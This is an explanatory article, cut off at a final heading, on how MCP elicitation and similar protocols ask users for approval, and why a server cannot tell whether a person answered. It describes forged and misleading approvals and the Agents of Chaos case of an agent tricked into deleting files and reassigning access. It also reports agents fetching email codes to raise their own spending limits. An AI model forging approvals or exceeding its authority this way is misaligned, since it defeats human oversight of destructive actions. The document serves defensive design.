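# Human-input requests in agent protocols and how to know that a person answered them

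## Input requests and what an answer can show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps such as searching files, sending messages, running commands and calling other programs. Agents often share work. A user's assistant may hand part of a job to a specialised agent at another company, and the two need a common format for the exchange. Several open protocols provide one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* covers communication between independent agents from different vendors.

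The server is the program that does the work, and the client is the program that communicates with the server on the user's behalf. An orchestrating agent, which hands work to other agents, often acts as the client too. When the server cannot or should not continue alone, it sends an input request, a message that pauses the work and asks for a value, choice or confirmation that should come from the user. The client is supposed to show the user the question and return the answer. In MCP, an input request is called elicitation.

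Some of these pauses are trivial. BeeAI's *Awaits*, an early description of the mechanism in a third protocol, gives the examples of confirming a restaurant and checking the location that the user's browser reports. Other pauses exist to prevent damage. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists deleting important data among the actions that should need extra confirmation, along with irreversible transfers and changes to security settings. Pausing for approval is common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running.

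Suppose Ines, who works in sales at a retailer, tells her assistant to clean up the customer database. The assistant, which is both the client and the orchestrating agent, passes the job to a database agent, which is the server. The database agent finds records that look out of date, pauses, and sends back the question "Delete 1,240 customer records?" Half a minute later, it receives "yes".

The meaning of that word depends partly on the protocol. MCP defines an affirmative reply as the user's explicit approval, though it doesn't prescribe how to ask the user. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on A2A tasks likewise describes the paused state as one in which the agent needs more input from the user. In BeeAI's protocol, however, the client "does not need to be human", so a program can validly answer "yes". The database agent cannot see what happened inside the assistant. A2A, for example,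 is designed to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state.

### Six questions about one "yes"

Before it deletes anything, the database agent might need to establish any of these:

- Did a person act at the moment of the answer?
- Which person was it?
- Did that person have the authority to order the deletion?
- Does the answer concern exactly this deletion?
- Is the answer fresh, or does it come from an earlier occasion?
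- Did the person see the question and understand it?

A shop assistant who hears a regular customer say "yes" across the counter learns most of these six things at once. When the answer passes between programs, it can show some of them without showing the others.

Suppose Ines is authorized to delete customer records and has set her assistant to approve any database request that touches fewer than 5,000 of them. When the assistant approves a deletion, the "yes" has real authority behind it, refers to the right deletion and arrives on time, but no person decided on that particular request. Security engineers know an older form of this problem, in which malware on a computer logs in as the owner while the owner is elsewhere. The *Glossary* of digital identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual countermeasure, "authentication intent", which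 requires the user to intervene in the login, for instance by pressing a button.

A button press shows little more than that a person was present. If Ines is at lunch and a colleague presses the button on her unlocked laptop, the wrong person has answered. Kodathala and colleagues recount a worse case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers tried to make agents fail. A person changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent mistook this person for the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

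User verification, a check such as a fingerprint or PIN that the person present is the one enrolled on the device, narrows down who could have answered, but it depends on the right person having been enrolled. In *I-HITL*, a formal study of human approval, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) distinguish "some human approved" from "this human approved" and treat linking the person to the device as something the service must do at enrolment. They note that even a correctly enrolled person can hand the device to somebody else, and that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent this.

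Even if we know that Ines answered, she may not be allowed to delete customer data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to each agent. Ines cannot give her assistant a right that she lacks, and her own rights can lapse. If she moved to another department last Friday, her fingerprint still matches on Monday, though she may no longer have the right to delete the data. The design in *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore checks every use of authority against the organisation's record of who may do what, and it applies the same record to employees and agents.

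An answer can also be authorised when nobody can identify who gave it. If three administrators share one login and any of them may delete records, nobody can establish afterwards which of them did. The retailer then has an authorised answer but no accountable person, meaning an identified person who had the authority to answer and must stand by the decision.

It is harder than the example suggests to tell whether the answer concerns this exact action, because "1,240 customer records" gives a count without identifying the records. If the database agent runs its search again after the "yes", or if a program in between alters the search, the agent may delete the records of 1,240 other customers even though the approval was genuine. European payment rules dealt with the same problem earlier. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorising a remote payment must be linked to the amount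 and the payee, that the payer must see both, and that changing either voids the code. They turn this idea into a test for agents, in which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

An approval can match the action exactly and still be stale. Suppose that on Monday Ines approves a list of customers for deletion. The job crashes, and the assistant resends her answer on Thursday, after forty of those customers have placed new orders. The person, the list and the question are still the same. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require that an approval carry a unique value and an expiry time, and that it trigger at most one execution.

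Ines herself, with full authority, might still give a fresh "yes" to exactly this deletion without understanding what it means. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how often something like this happens. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person twelve requests from an agent, six harmless and six that violated the user's original instructions. With a short conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests and answered 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests when the screen showed the original instructions, the exact details of the action and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% when it arranged the same facts around a single statement of the consequence.

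The difference between those last two screens could be due to chance, since the study's range of plausible values includes zero. The exact rates are also uncertain because they come from 80 unpaid volunteers judging prepared scenarios. But the difference between the short prompt and the fuller screens is large, and "Delete 1,240 customer records?" is a short prompt. If Ines had told her assistant to spare anyone with an open complaint, she couldn't tell from that question that the list includes such people. Fuller screens also take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and more than 30 with either of the detailed ones. Even with the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of what they should have refused.

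### Four ways in which no person answers

When nobody decided on the deletion, the remedy depends on how the "yes" came about.

Ines may have set up the automation herself, as with her 5,000-record rule. Honest labelling solves the problem in this case. A reply with the note "approved under a standing rule that Ines set on 3 November" would let the operator of the database agent decide whether a standing rule is good enough for deleting customer records. This assumes that Ines has no reason to hide the rule. She does have a reason if company policy requires a person to review every deletion and she finds the reviews tedious. Breckenridge and colleagues define a stronger version of their security goal for people who try to delegate their approvals to an agent, whether out of laziness or so that they can blame the agent later.

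Developers may also design an intermediate agent to answer routine questions itself, using the task description. The assistant then compares "clean up the database" with the question it has received and replies "yes", and Ines may never learn that there was a question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises the problem of who is accountable when one agent asks another to delete a file, and recommends a log entry for every such exchange. Its sample entry has fields for both agents' identities, the permissions in use and the outcome, but none for whether a person decided. Here too, labelling the answer as the agent's would be enough, and developers who openly chose this behaviour have little reason to omit the label.

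A model can also wrongly treat approval as given. Ines typed "looks good" under a summary of the search results, and the assistant's model took this as consent to delete. Labelling helps only if something other than the model writes the label. A model that has misread the conversation will mistakenly mark the answer "approved by user", which leaves the database agent worse informed than no label would. Ordinary code around the model can do better if it records an approval only when someone clicks a button under the actual question, and if the model can neither write to the record nor operate the button.

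Finally, the client's maker, an intruder or the agent itself may have arranged for the client to report a human approval that never took place. A label doesn't help, because the client fills it in. The database agent needs proof, but Breckenridge and colleagues show that no proof is possible in the most common arrangement, where a human and a service communicate only through a platform that an agent controls. They prove that any protocol in this arrangement that lets an honest human's approval through also lets the platform forge one.

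In the model, the human starts with no secret that the platform lacks. The platform reads everything the human receives and can send anything the human could send. It can therefore work out what an approving human would reply and send that reply while the real human refuses, so the service can receive the same messages whether the human approves or refuses.

A one-time code sent by email is an exception to this result only if the agent cannot open the inbox. In experiments by the same researchers, agents with access to the user's email often fetched such codes on their own and used them to raise their spending limits. The service needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate device that the human carries, or a bank branch. If it relies on a device, it must also have grounds to believe that it is dealing with that device and not with an imitation that the agent runs. Attestation,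 a signed statement from the device or its manufacturer about where a key came from, can provide those grounds.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and challenges

Most proposals for such proof combine the same few cryptographic parts.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or construct an input to fit a given hash. If the database agent hashes the delete command together with the list of 1,240 record numbers, swapping one customer for another changes the hash. Both sides must first agree on an exact format for the action, because even an extra space changes the hash.

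A private key is a secret number with a matching public key that anyone may know. Others can use the public key to check what was produced with the private key, but they cannot feasibly work out the private key from it.

A digital signature is made by applying a private key to data, usually to a hash of the data. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key made the signature and that the data have not changed since. According to NIST, this shows that the data came from "a specific entity in possession of the private key", which need not be a person. If Ines keeps her key in a file that the assistant can read, the assistant can produce signatures that pass every check hers would pass. There is also a caveat about the mathematics. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.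 The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat, and NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected.

Signatures do not expire by themselves, so a copy of Monday's signed "yes" passes the same check on Thursday. A one-time challenge closes that gap. The verifier, the party that checks the evidence, sends a value it has never used before (a nonce) and accepts only a signature that covers it. In the example, the database agent would compute the hash *h* of the deletion, pick a nonce *n*, and wait for

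*s* = Sign(private key, *h* and *n*).

It would check *s* with Ines's public key, mark *n* as used, and delete only the records that went into *h*. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar kind of approval, in which the approver signs the hash of one action, so the approval covers only that action and nobody can replay it.

The signature covers *h*, a string of characters that means nothing to Ines, so she relies on a screen to show her what it stands for. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey, a signing key held on the user's device, signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user sees whatever the surrounding page shows. An assistant that controls that page could display "Archive 12 test records?", wait for Ines to touch the sensor, and send the database agent a valid, fresh signature for deleting 1,240 customers.

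## What a server receives from MCP elicitation

If the retailer's database agent is an MCP server, it sends its question about the 1,240 records as an elicitation. MCP added this message in its June 2025 revision. The November 2025 revision added a way to send the user to a web page, and the July 2026 revision changed how questions and answers are sent. Model Context Protocol's July release announcement (2026) reports that developers were by then downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that elicitation was generally available in Claude. 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives two examples close to Ines's case. Supabase, which hosts databases, can ask for confirmation before it runs a destructive command, and GitHub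 can make the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it.

### A form and its reply

In form mode, the server describes a small form for the client to display. For the deletion, the request could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Delete 1,240 customer records?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
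      "properties": {
        "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
      },
      "required": ["confirm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `method` line marks the message as an elicitation, and `message` holds the text for the user. `requestedSchema` describes the fields of the form. Here there is one field, `confirm`, which holds true or false, starts as false, and must appear in the reply. This reply lets the deletion go ahead:

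```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": { "confirm": true }
}
```

The `action` field has three possible values. The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, defines `accept` as "User explicitly approved and submitted with data". `decline` means the user refused, and `cancel` means the user dismissed the question without choosing. The `content` field holds the submitted values.

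The reply has no field for a name, an account, the time of the answer, a signature or a hash of the question. The specification defines when a client should send `accept`, but a client whose developer ignored the definition sends the same text. The specification's examples of `cancel` include closing the dialog and pressing Escape, but also a browser that failed to load, so the server can receive the same reply for a technical fault as for a user's decision not to choose.

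`content` doesn't show how a value got there either. If the database agent had set the default for `confirm` to true, Ines could have approved the deletion by pressing "Submit" without touching the box. The reply would be the same as if she had ticked it herself. MCP originally allowed defaults only for yes/no fields. SEP-1034, a numbered MCP change proposal, extended them to text, numbers and choices so that users wouldn't have to type obvious information. GitHub's request for the repository name makes it harder to approve a deletion absent-mindedly, if the field starts out empty. It doesn't stop a program from answering, because the agent trying to delete the repository already has the name.

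The client and server can both check an answer against the schema, for example to confirm that an email address is correctly formatted, but a script can pass that check as easily as a person can. The schema must be a flat list of simple fields, which makes forms easier for clients to build but gives the server few useful ways to present 1,240 customers.

### What the client owes the user

The June 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol specification recommended that client applications show which server is asking, let users review and change their answers, and offer a clear way to decline. The current text requires all three. Developers still decide how their clients present the question, which makes sense because a phone app, a command line and a voice assistant can't all show the same dialog.

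This freedom makes it hard to judge Ines's 5,000-record rule. Under a strict reading of the protocol, the assistant violates it because Ines can't review the answer before it is sent. The assistant's developer could reply that she reviewed the answer when she set the rule. The database agent receives the same `accept` whichever reading is right.

The database agent also cannot find out in advance whether a person is available. A client must declare in each request whether it supports elicitation, and it should also include its name and version in `clientInfo`. Both describe software, and a script that runs at night with nobody logged in can send the same information.

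Some published sample code behaves this way. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* documents a service that relays MCP messages, and includes five sample clients for form mode. In each, an agent tries to delete a file called "important-file". Four of the five print the server's question and immediately return `accept` with `confirm` set to true. The fifth calls a function that is supposed to get the user's input. The automatic answers are placeholders, and a comment in one of the four marks where the developer should ask the user. But a developer who copies one of the four without adding that step has a client that approves every deletion.

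AWS also advises server developers to prepare for clients that do not support elicitation, for example by using default values or skipping the operation. Skipping a deletion leaves the data in place, but if the default is "yes", the server deletes the data based on an automated answer it supplied itself.

A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors with coding agents, adopts MCP's forms and its three reply actions. One benefit it lists is that clients could store a user's earlier answers and suggest them again.

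### Answers that travel with a second call

Before July 2026, a remote server usually sent its question over a connection that it then kept open while it waited. Large services run many copies of a server and spread incoming messages among them. Ines's answer could reach copy B while copy A was still waiting for it, and the operator needed expensive shared storage to bring the two together. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, report that this complexity kept the use of elicitation very low on many remote servers or blocked it altogether. They also point out that a user may take days or months to answer. Their proposal, SEP-2322, became part of the July revision. It works like this:

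1. The client calls a tool on the server, for example "clean up the customer database".
2. The server ends the call with the result `input_required`. The result contains `inputRequests`, a set of questions with a key for each, and often `requestState`, a string in which the server can save its progress.
3. The client obtains the answers.
4. The client makes the original call again as a new request. It adds the answers as `inputResponses`, under the same keys, and returns `requestState` unchanged.
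5. Any copy of the server can now finish the job, because the second call contains everything it needs.

Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a bug tracker. An agent tries to mark bug 4522 as resolved, and the server asks for the reason. The answer is "Duplicate", so the server asks which bug is the original and puts the word "Duplicate" in `requestState`. The next call returns that word and the number of the original bug, 4301, and the server makes the change without having stored anything between calls.

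The client thus holds the string containing the server's notes, and Roth and colleagues call the client "an untrusted intermediary". They require servers to validate whatever the client sends back. Where tampering is a concern, they recommend encrypting or signing the string so that the server can detect any change. If the string contains data about a particular user, the server must also tie it to that user so that nobody else can submit it.

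The database agent could put this to good use. Let *h* again be the hash of the deletion, *u* Ines's account, *e* an expiry time, and *k* a secret key that only the copies of the server hold. The server sends *h*, *u* and *e* as `requestState`, together with

*t* = MAC(*k*; *h*, *u*, *e*).

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a tag that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. When the second call arrives, the server recomputes *t*, compares *u* with the account that is calling, and checks that *e* has not passed. It also compares *h* with the deletion it is about to run. Without this last comparison, a dishonest assistant could ask Ines about twelve test records, get a "yes", and then repeat the call with the list of customers.

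A server that sends no `requestState` and keeps no records of its own can't even check whether it sent a request. The client could include `accept` in its first call.

So *t* proves that the server issued this question about this deletion to this account. It proves nothing about the answer, because the `accept` is in `inputResponses`, which the assistant writes and *t* does not cover. The bug tracker has the same weakness. Its server can encrypt the word "Duplicate" before passing it to the client, but this protects only the server's record that the client sent "Duplicate" earlier. It doesn't show whether the user chose that word or a model guessed it.

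The tag doesn't limit Ines's "yes" to a single use either. A server that stores nothing cannot tell the first repeat of a call from the second. To prevent reuse, it has to store a list of the approvals it has accepted.

`inputRequests` can also carry sampling requests, in which the server asks the client's language model to generate text. In one example from Roth and colleagues, the server asks the user for a GitHub username and the model for the capital of France. The model's answer, "Paris", comes back with the model's exact name and version. The username comes back as `accept` and "octocat". If the client had put both questions to the same model, the server would still see a model's name on only one answer.

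The client fills in the model's name, so the name doesn't prove where the answer came from. It does show that MCP's designers had already provided a field for an answer's source when the answer came from a model. *Key Changes* for the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol marks sampling for removal after at least twelve months.

### A web page of the server's own

In URL mode, the answer does not pass through the client. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed this mode in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* for passwords, payments and access to other companies' services. Without it, they argued, servers would use insecure workarounds, such as asking for secret keys in ordinary forms, where the client can read them. The proposal, SEP-1036, entered MCP in November 2025.

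In this mode the server sends a web address and a short explanation. The client must show the user the full address and get consent before opening it. It must not fetch the page in advance, and it must open the page in a way that prevents the client and its language model from reading the contents or the user's input. On an iPhone, for example, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends a type of browser window that the app cannot inspect and advises against a type that it can.

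Here, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the reply has no `content`. Whatever the user does on the page goes straight from the browser to the server. In the November 2025 version, the server could notify the client when the user had finished. The July 2026 revision removed that notice, so the client now repeats its original call and the server checks its own records.

This is a large improvement for the deletion. The database company could build a page that lists the records, marks customers with open complaints and has a "Delete" button at the bottom. An assistant that only relays the address cannot reword the question. If a client returned `accept` without asking anyone, as the AWS samples do in form mode, the server would still wait for someone to press the button.

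It is less clear whether the specification intends this use. It forbids servers to rely on URL mode to authorize users' access to the server itself, which MCP's separate login procedure handles. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post by a login software vendor, treats confirmation from an already authorized user as a different case, but concedes that the specification does not clearly define the boundary between the two.

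### Alice, Bob and the forwarded link

A link can also reach the wrong person. The specification describes an attack in which two people, Alice and Bob, use the same honest server. Suppose the server can connect to an online file store for its users.

Alice asks for something that requires access to the file store. The server creates a link to the page where a user can grant that access, and Alice's client displays the link. Instead of opening it, she sends it to Bob. Bob assumes he is connecting his own account and grants access. The file store then issues a token, a string that gives the server access to Bob's files. The server saves the token under Alice's name because her request produced the link, so Alice can now reach Bob's files through the server.

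A person acted at every step, and Bob did consent. The attack works because the server never checks that the person who opened the link is the person who started the request.

The specification therefore requires the server to make that check. In the suggested design, the link first opens a page on the server's own site. The server then compares the permanent account identifier from the login that Alice's client used with the one from the browser session that opened the page. If Bob opens the link, his session has his own identifier, so the two don't match and the server doesn't send him on to the file store.

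The detour through the server's own page lets the server make a check at the beginning of the process. Barbettini and Dawson had already asked for this check and another at the end, but the link in their example led directly to GitHub's authorization page, so the server had no page on which to make the first check.

For the deletion, a successful check shows that a browser logged in to Ines's account opened the page, and that the request came from a client logged in to the same account. It doesn't show that Ines was at the keyboard. A colleague at her unlocked laptop or an agent operating her browser would use the same browser session. The specification forbids links with a built-in login because a malicious client could use one to impersonate the user, but an agent that already controls the logged-in browser doesn't need one.

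The check is also a poor fit for some approvals. If company policy requires Ines's manager to confirm large deletions, the manager should open the page, rather than the user who started the request. The server would need a separate rule for whose approval to accept.

A match also doesn't show when Ines last logged in. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. An existing internet standard, RFC 9470, lets a server reject a login as too old or too weak and request a new one. MCP's authorization rules include none of that standard's terms, and their "step-up" procedure deals with missing permissions, not old or weak logins. WorkOS warns against confusing the two problems, because an agent that responds to a user's absence by requesting broader permissions gains power while nobody is watching.

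The database company can close much of this gap by requiring Ines to log in again before the "Delete" button on its own page works. WorkOS recommends this, and also recommends tying each approval to a hash of the exact operation and accepting that approval only once.

### A field for who answered

For form mode, the simplest fix is an extra field in which the client declares who answered, such as `responder` with the values "user", "rule" and "model". The natural place for it is `_meta`, an optional field that lets MCP messages carry extra information. The July 2026 revision accidentally dropped `_meta` from elicitation replies, but the draft of the next revision restores it.

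Suppose a server receives 100 approvals. People gave 60 of them, honest clients automated 30, and dishonest clients automated the other 10. In today's format all 100 look alike, and 60% come from people. With the new field, the honest clients label their 30 automated answers correctly. That leaves 70 marked "user", and 60 of those (86%) came from people.

This helps an operator who wants to know how much is automated. The database agent could accept a standing rule for small clean-ups and send large ones to a web page. The field might also expose careless code. The developer of a client like those in the AWS samples would have to write "user" into a program that asks nobody, and a code reviewer would be more likely to notice the mistake.

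The label becomes less useful once something depends on it. If the server starts to reject answers marked "rule", people who find reviews tedious have a reason to switch to a client that always writes "user". If 20 of the 30 answers honestly labelled "rule" become "user" in this way, 90 approvals are marked "user" and 60 of them are genuine. That is 67%, hardly better than having no field. The 10 dishonest answers are marked "user" both before and after the switch, and they will include those from anyone trying to destroy the retailer's customer data.

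A server can usually believe the label "rule" or "model", because a client rarely gains anything by hiding a person's involvement. It should trust the label "user" only as much as it trusts the client that wrote it. The specification similarly tells servers not to rely on a client's unverified statement about who the user is, since a client can forge it. The retailer and the database company could agree by contract on one client and trust its labels, but `clientInfo` would not prove that the agreed client was in use, because any program can send the same name and version.

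In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index of change proposals listed 46 entries, none of which adds a field for the responder or a signature on the reply. Every entry is accepted or final, so unfinished drafts may be missing from it. One missing draft is SEP-1763, on interceptors, which concerns what an agent may do and what evidence its actions leave behind. In July, WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) described the draft as still open, though some companies were already running systems based on it.

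Agentic AI Foundation's *CHAP* presents a separate protocol that runs alongside MCP and records human approvals, corrections and handoffs. Other designs sign records of the agent's actions. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard, specifies a signed receipt with the name of the tool, the decision on whether to allow the call, and the time. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes software that checks each tool call against a written policy inside a protected area of the processor and signs the result. An outsider can then verify, without trusting the software's operator, which rules it applied. Neither signature covers who answered an elicitation, so if a client sends an `accept` that no person gave, the deletion that follows can still have a valid signed record.

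## Coding assistants that answer for their user

Some coding assistants answer automatically as a finished feature, unlike the AWS samples, which approve every deletion because they are unfinished. A coding assistant is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Two examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, act as MCP clients. According to django-stateless-mcp's *Recipe*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for building MCP servers, Claude Code added elicitation in March 2026, and the command-line version of Codex added it in April.

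Claude Code and Codex can both reply to a server's question without showing it to anyone. Claude Code lets its users automate any reply, including an acceptance. The Codex setting for elicitations automates only refusals.

### A script that fills in the form

Claude Code normally shows an elicitation as a dialog. Users can change this with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs when a certain event occurs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes two hooks for elicitations. One of them, `Elicitation`, runs before the dialog appears and can answer in its place.

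The documentation's example deals with a question that always has the same answer. Suppose Tomas, a programmer at the retailer, keeps his team's tasks in an issue tracker that is also an MCP server. Whenever Claude Code files a task, the tracker asks for a project key, and Tomas always types "DOCS". With the hook installed, this happens instead:

1. The tracker sends a form with one field, `project_key`.
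2. Claude Code starts the script and gives it the server's name, the message and the description of the form.
3. The script checks that `project_key` is the only field. If it isn't, the script prints nothing and Tomas sees the usual dialog.
4. If it is, the script prints `accept` and the value `DOCS`.
5. Claude Code sends both to the tracker, and no dialog appears.

The tracker receives this:

```json
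{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": { "project_key": "DOCS" }
}
```

The tracker would have received the same text if Tomas had typed the key. He chose this answer in advance, much as Ines did with her 5,000-record rule, and the tracker's developers probably wanted no more than that for a project key.

If Tomas starts Claude Code in debug mode, he can see the difference in the log on his own computer, which contains a line with the words "Elicitation resolved by hook", followed by the answer. Claude Code therefore has the information that a self-declared responder field would carry, but doesn't send it to the server.

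The script checks the name of the field but ignores the message. This weakness matters more for other questions. Suppose a new version of the tracker sends the message "Type the project key to confirm that you want to delete this project", with `project_key` still the only field. The script would fill in "DOCS" and confirm the deletion. Tomas could make the script safer by also having it compare the message, which Claude Code passes along, with the one he expects.

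A hook can also call a web service or a tool on another MCP server. For some events, Claude Code offers ready-made hooks in which a language model makes the decision, but not for elicitations. This limits what Tomas can set up in a few lines, but the tracker still can't assume that a person answered, because his script or web service could pass the question to a model and return the model's answer.

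### Changing an answer after the user has given it

The `ElicitationResult` hook runs after the user has responded and before Claude Code sends the reply. It can let the answer through, change it or block it. In Anthropic's example, a user types "alice" and the hook changes it to "alice@example.com", the form the server needs.

This hook also runs when the user declines or closes the dialog, and its action replaces the user's. Anthropic warns that a hook must check whether the user accepted before it returns `accept`, because otherwise it turns a refusal into an acceptance. A programmer can cause this by leaving the check out of a script meant only to tidy up usernames.

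For the tracker's question, all of these events produce the same reply:

| What happened on Tomas's computer | What the tracker receives |
| :- | :- |
| Tomas typed "DOCS" and submitted the form | `accept`, "DOCS" |
| A script supplied "DOCS" and no dialog appeared | `accept`, "DOCS" |
| Tomas typed "docs" and a hook changed it to capitals | `accept`, "DOCS" |
| Tomas declined and a faulty hook replaced his answer | `accept`, "DOCS" |

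The last row is worse than the second because somebody considered the request and said no, whereas in the second row nobody considered it.

Server developers can guard against some of these accidents. The deletion tool in django-stateless-mcp's example runs only if the reply contains both `accept` and a `confirm` field set to true. A faulty hook written for usernames would probably return `accept` without that field, so the tool would cancel the deletion. A server that checked only for `accept` would go ahead with the deletion. The extra field would not stop a hook written to approve deletions, because its author would include `confirm`.

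An `Elicitation` hook can also decline a request, and the server then receives the same `decline` as if the user had refused. Claude Code shows the hook's reason to neither the server nor the user. If several hooks respond to one request, any `decline` overrides an `accept`. However, Claude Code ignored one of the documented ways to decline from version 2.1.105 until a fix in version 2.1.284, so a company that used it to block certain answers had no protection during that period.

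A company might also want to use `ElicitationResult` to record every answer. But Claude Code doesn't run this hook when an `Elicitation` hook has already answered, so the record would contain the answers that went through the dialog and omit the ones a script supplied.

The person at the keyboard may not have written the hook or even know about it. Tomas can install one for himself, but a colleague can also save one in the project's shared settings, and plugins can include them. An administrator can install hooks for the whole organisation and block all others except those in plugins the administrator has made compulsory. If a colleague added the project-key script last spring, the `accept` that the tracker receives reflects that colleague's decision, and Tomas may never have agreed to it.

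### What Codex shows, refuses and reviews

Codex has separate settings for when it stops to ask and who answers. `approval_policy` controls when it asks, and one of its options lets users treat each kind of question separately. For elicitations, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a switch called `mcp_elicitations`. When it is on, elicitations can reach the user "instead of being auto-rejected". OpenAI's *示例配置*, a more recent sample settings file in Chinese, still includes the switch.

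According to *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, the server receives `decline` when the switch is off or when the whole policy is set to `never`. Vaughan describes the `never` setting as standard for automated jobs that build and test software. The reply again attributes a decision to a user who didn't make one, this time a refusal.

*Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* (charley-oai, 2026) added the second setting, `approvals_reviewer`, to the Codex code in March 2026. By default, the user reviews each request. The alternative sends requests to a second AI agent, a feature that OpenAI now calls Auto-review. Users have been able to turn it on with the flag `--approve-for-me` since August, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026).

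Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. To do something outside those limits, the main agent has to request approval. With Auto-review on, the request goes to the reviewer instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the conversation, including the user's messages and the results of earlier steps. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning.

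The reviewer then applies a written policy, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, that divides requests by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient evidence that the user authorised them, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the review crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in one turn, Codex interrupts the agent. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one attempt, which the reviewer also examines.

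Auto-review does not appear to accept questions from MCP servers (elicitations) on the user's behalf, though the evidence is less clear here. The March change explicitly excluded elicitations that reach Codex through an agent to which it has delegated work. OpenAI's current documentation lists the requests that go to the reviewer, including commands and file edits outside the sandbox, blocked network requests, visits to new websites, and MCP tool calls that need approval, but it does not list elicitations. Vaughan writes that the reviewer screens elicitations, but only to decide whether the user sees the form, which the user still fills in.

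Codex's request for permission to use a tool is easy to confuse with a question from the server that runs the tool. Before Codex calls a tool that deletes customer records, it may prompt the user with "May the agent use this tool?" Once the tool is running, the server may send the question "Delete 1,240 customer records?" When another program displays Codex's prompts, Codex can also format its own request as an elicitation. OpenClaw, an agent platform that can run Codex, recognises these requests by a label in the `_meta` field and sends them through its own approval process. If it can't translate one into an approval question, it returns `decline`.

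With Auto-review on, the reviewer can answer Codex's question, while the server's question still goes to the user or gets an automatic refusal. An MCP server can mark a tool as destructive, and OpenAI states that Codex always requires approval before it calls such a tool. Under Auto-review that approval can come from the reviewer, and the server receives an ordinary tool call either way, so a server that sends no question of its own can't tell whether a person confirmed a deletion. django-stateless-mcp advises developers to send an elicitation as well as marking destructive tools, because the mark is only a hint to the client.

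### When nobody is there

Suppose the customer clean-up runs at three in the morning and the server asks for confirmation. The client can wait, refuse or accept.

An unanswered request can block the whole job. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a fault that occurred when Codex itself acted as the server and the client could not answer elicitations. Codex set no time limit, so the call never ended. The proposed fix treated 30 seconds without an answer as a refusal.

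Refusing also has a drawback, because the clean-up doesn't happen. Whether this is acceptable depends on the question. django-stateless-mcp distinguishes between filling in missing details and confirming a deletion. A tool that creates a customer record should still work without elicitation if the agent has supplied valid details, but one that deletes a customer should do nothing unless it receives a confirmation.

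The better default depends on the stakes. Suppose that in 100 nightly clean-ups the list of customers is right 98 times and wrong twice. Refusing by default postpones 98 good clean-ups until somebody arrives in the morning, while accepting by default carries out two wrong deletions. Accepting is better only if one wrong deletion does less harm than 49 delays. That could be true for temporary files, but it is very unlikely for customer records that the retailer can't restore. The server's developers know which kind of data is being deleted, but the client's settings determine the default.

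It is not certain how Codex replies to elicitations in its most permissive mode, which turns off both the sandbox and approvals. According to the same post from April, Codex accepts them all automatically in this mode so that trusted servers can continue without a person. OpenAI recommends against the mode and summarises it as "No sandbox; no approvals", which is consistent with either accepting or declining. If Vaughan is right, a server would receive `decline` from a Codex user who chose `never` and `accept` from one who chose the permissive mode, though neither user would have seen the question.

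### Why users want fewer questions

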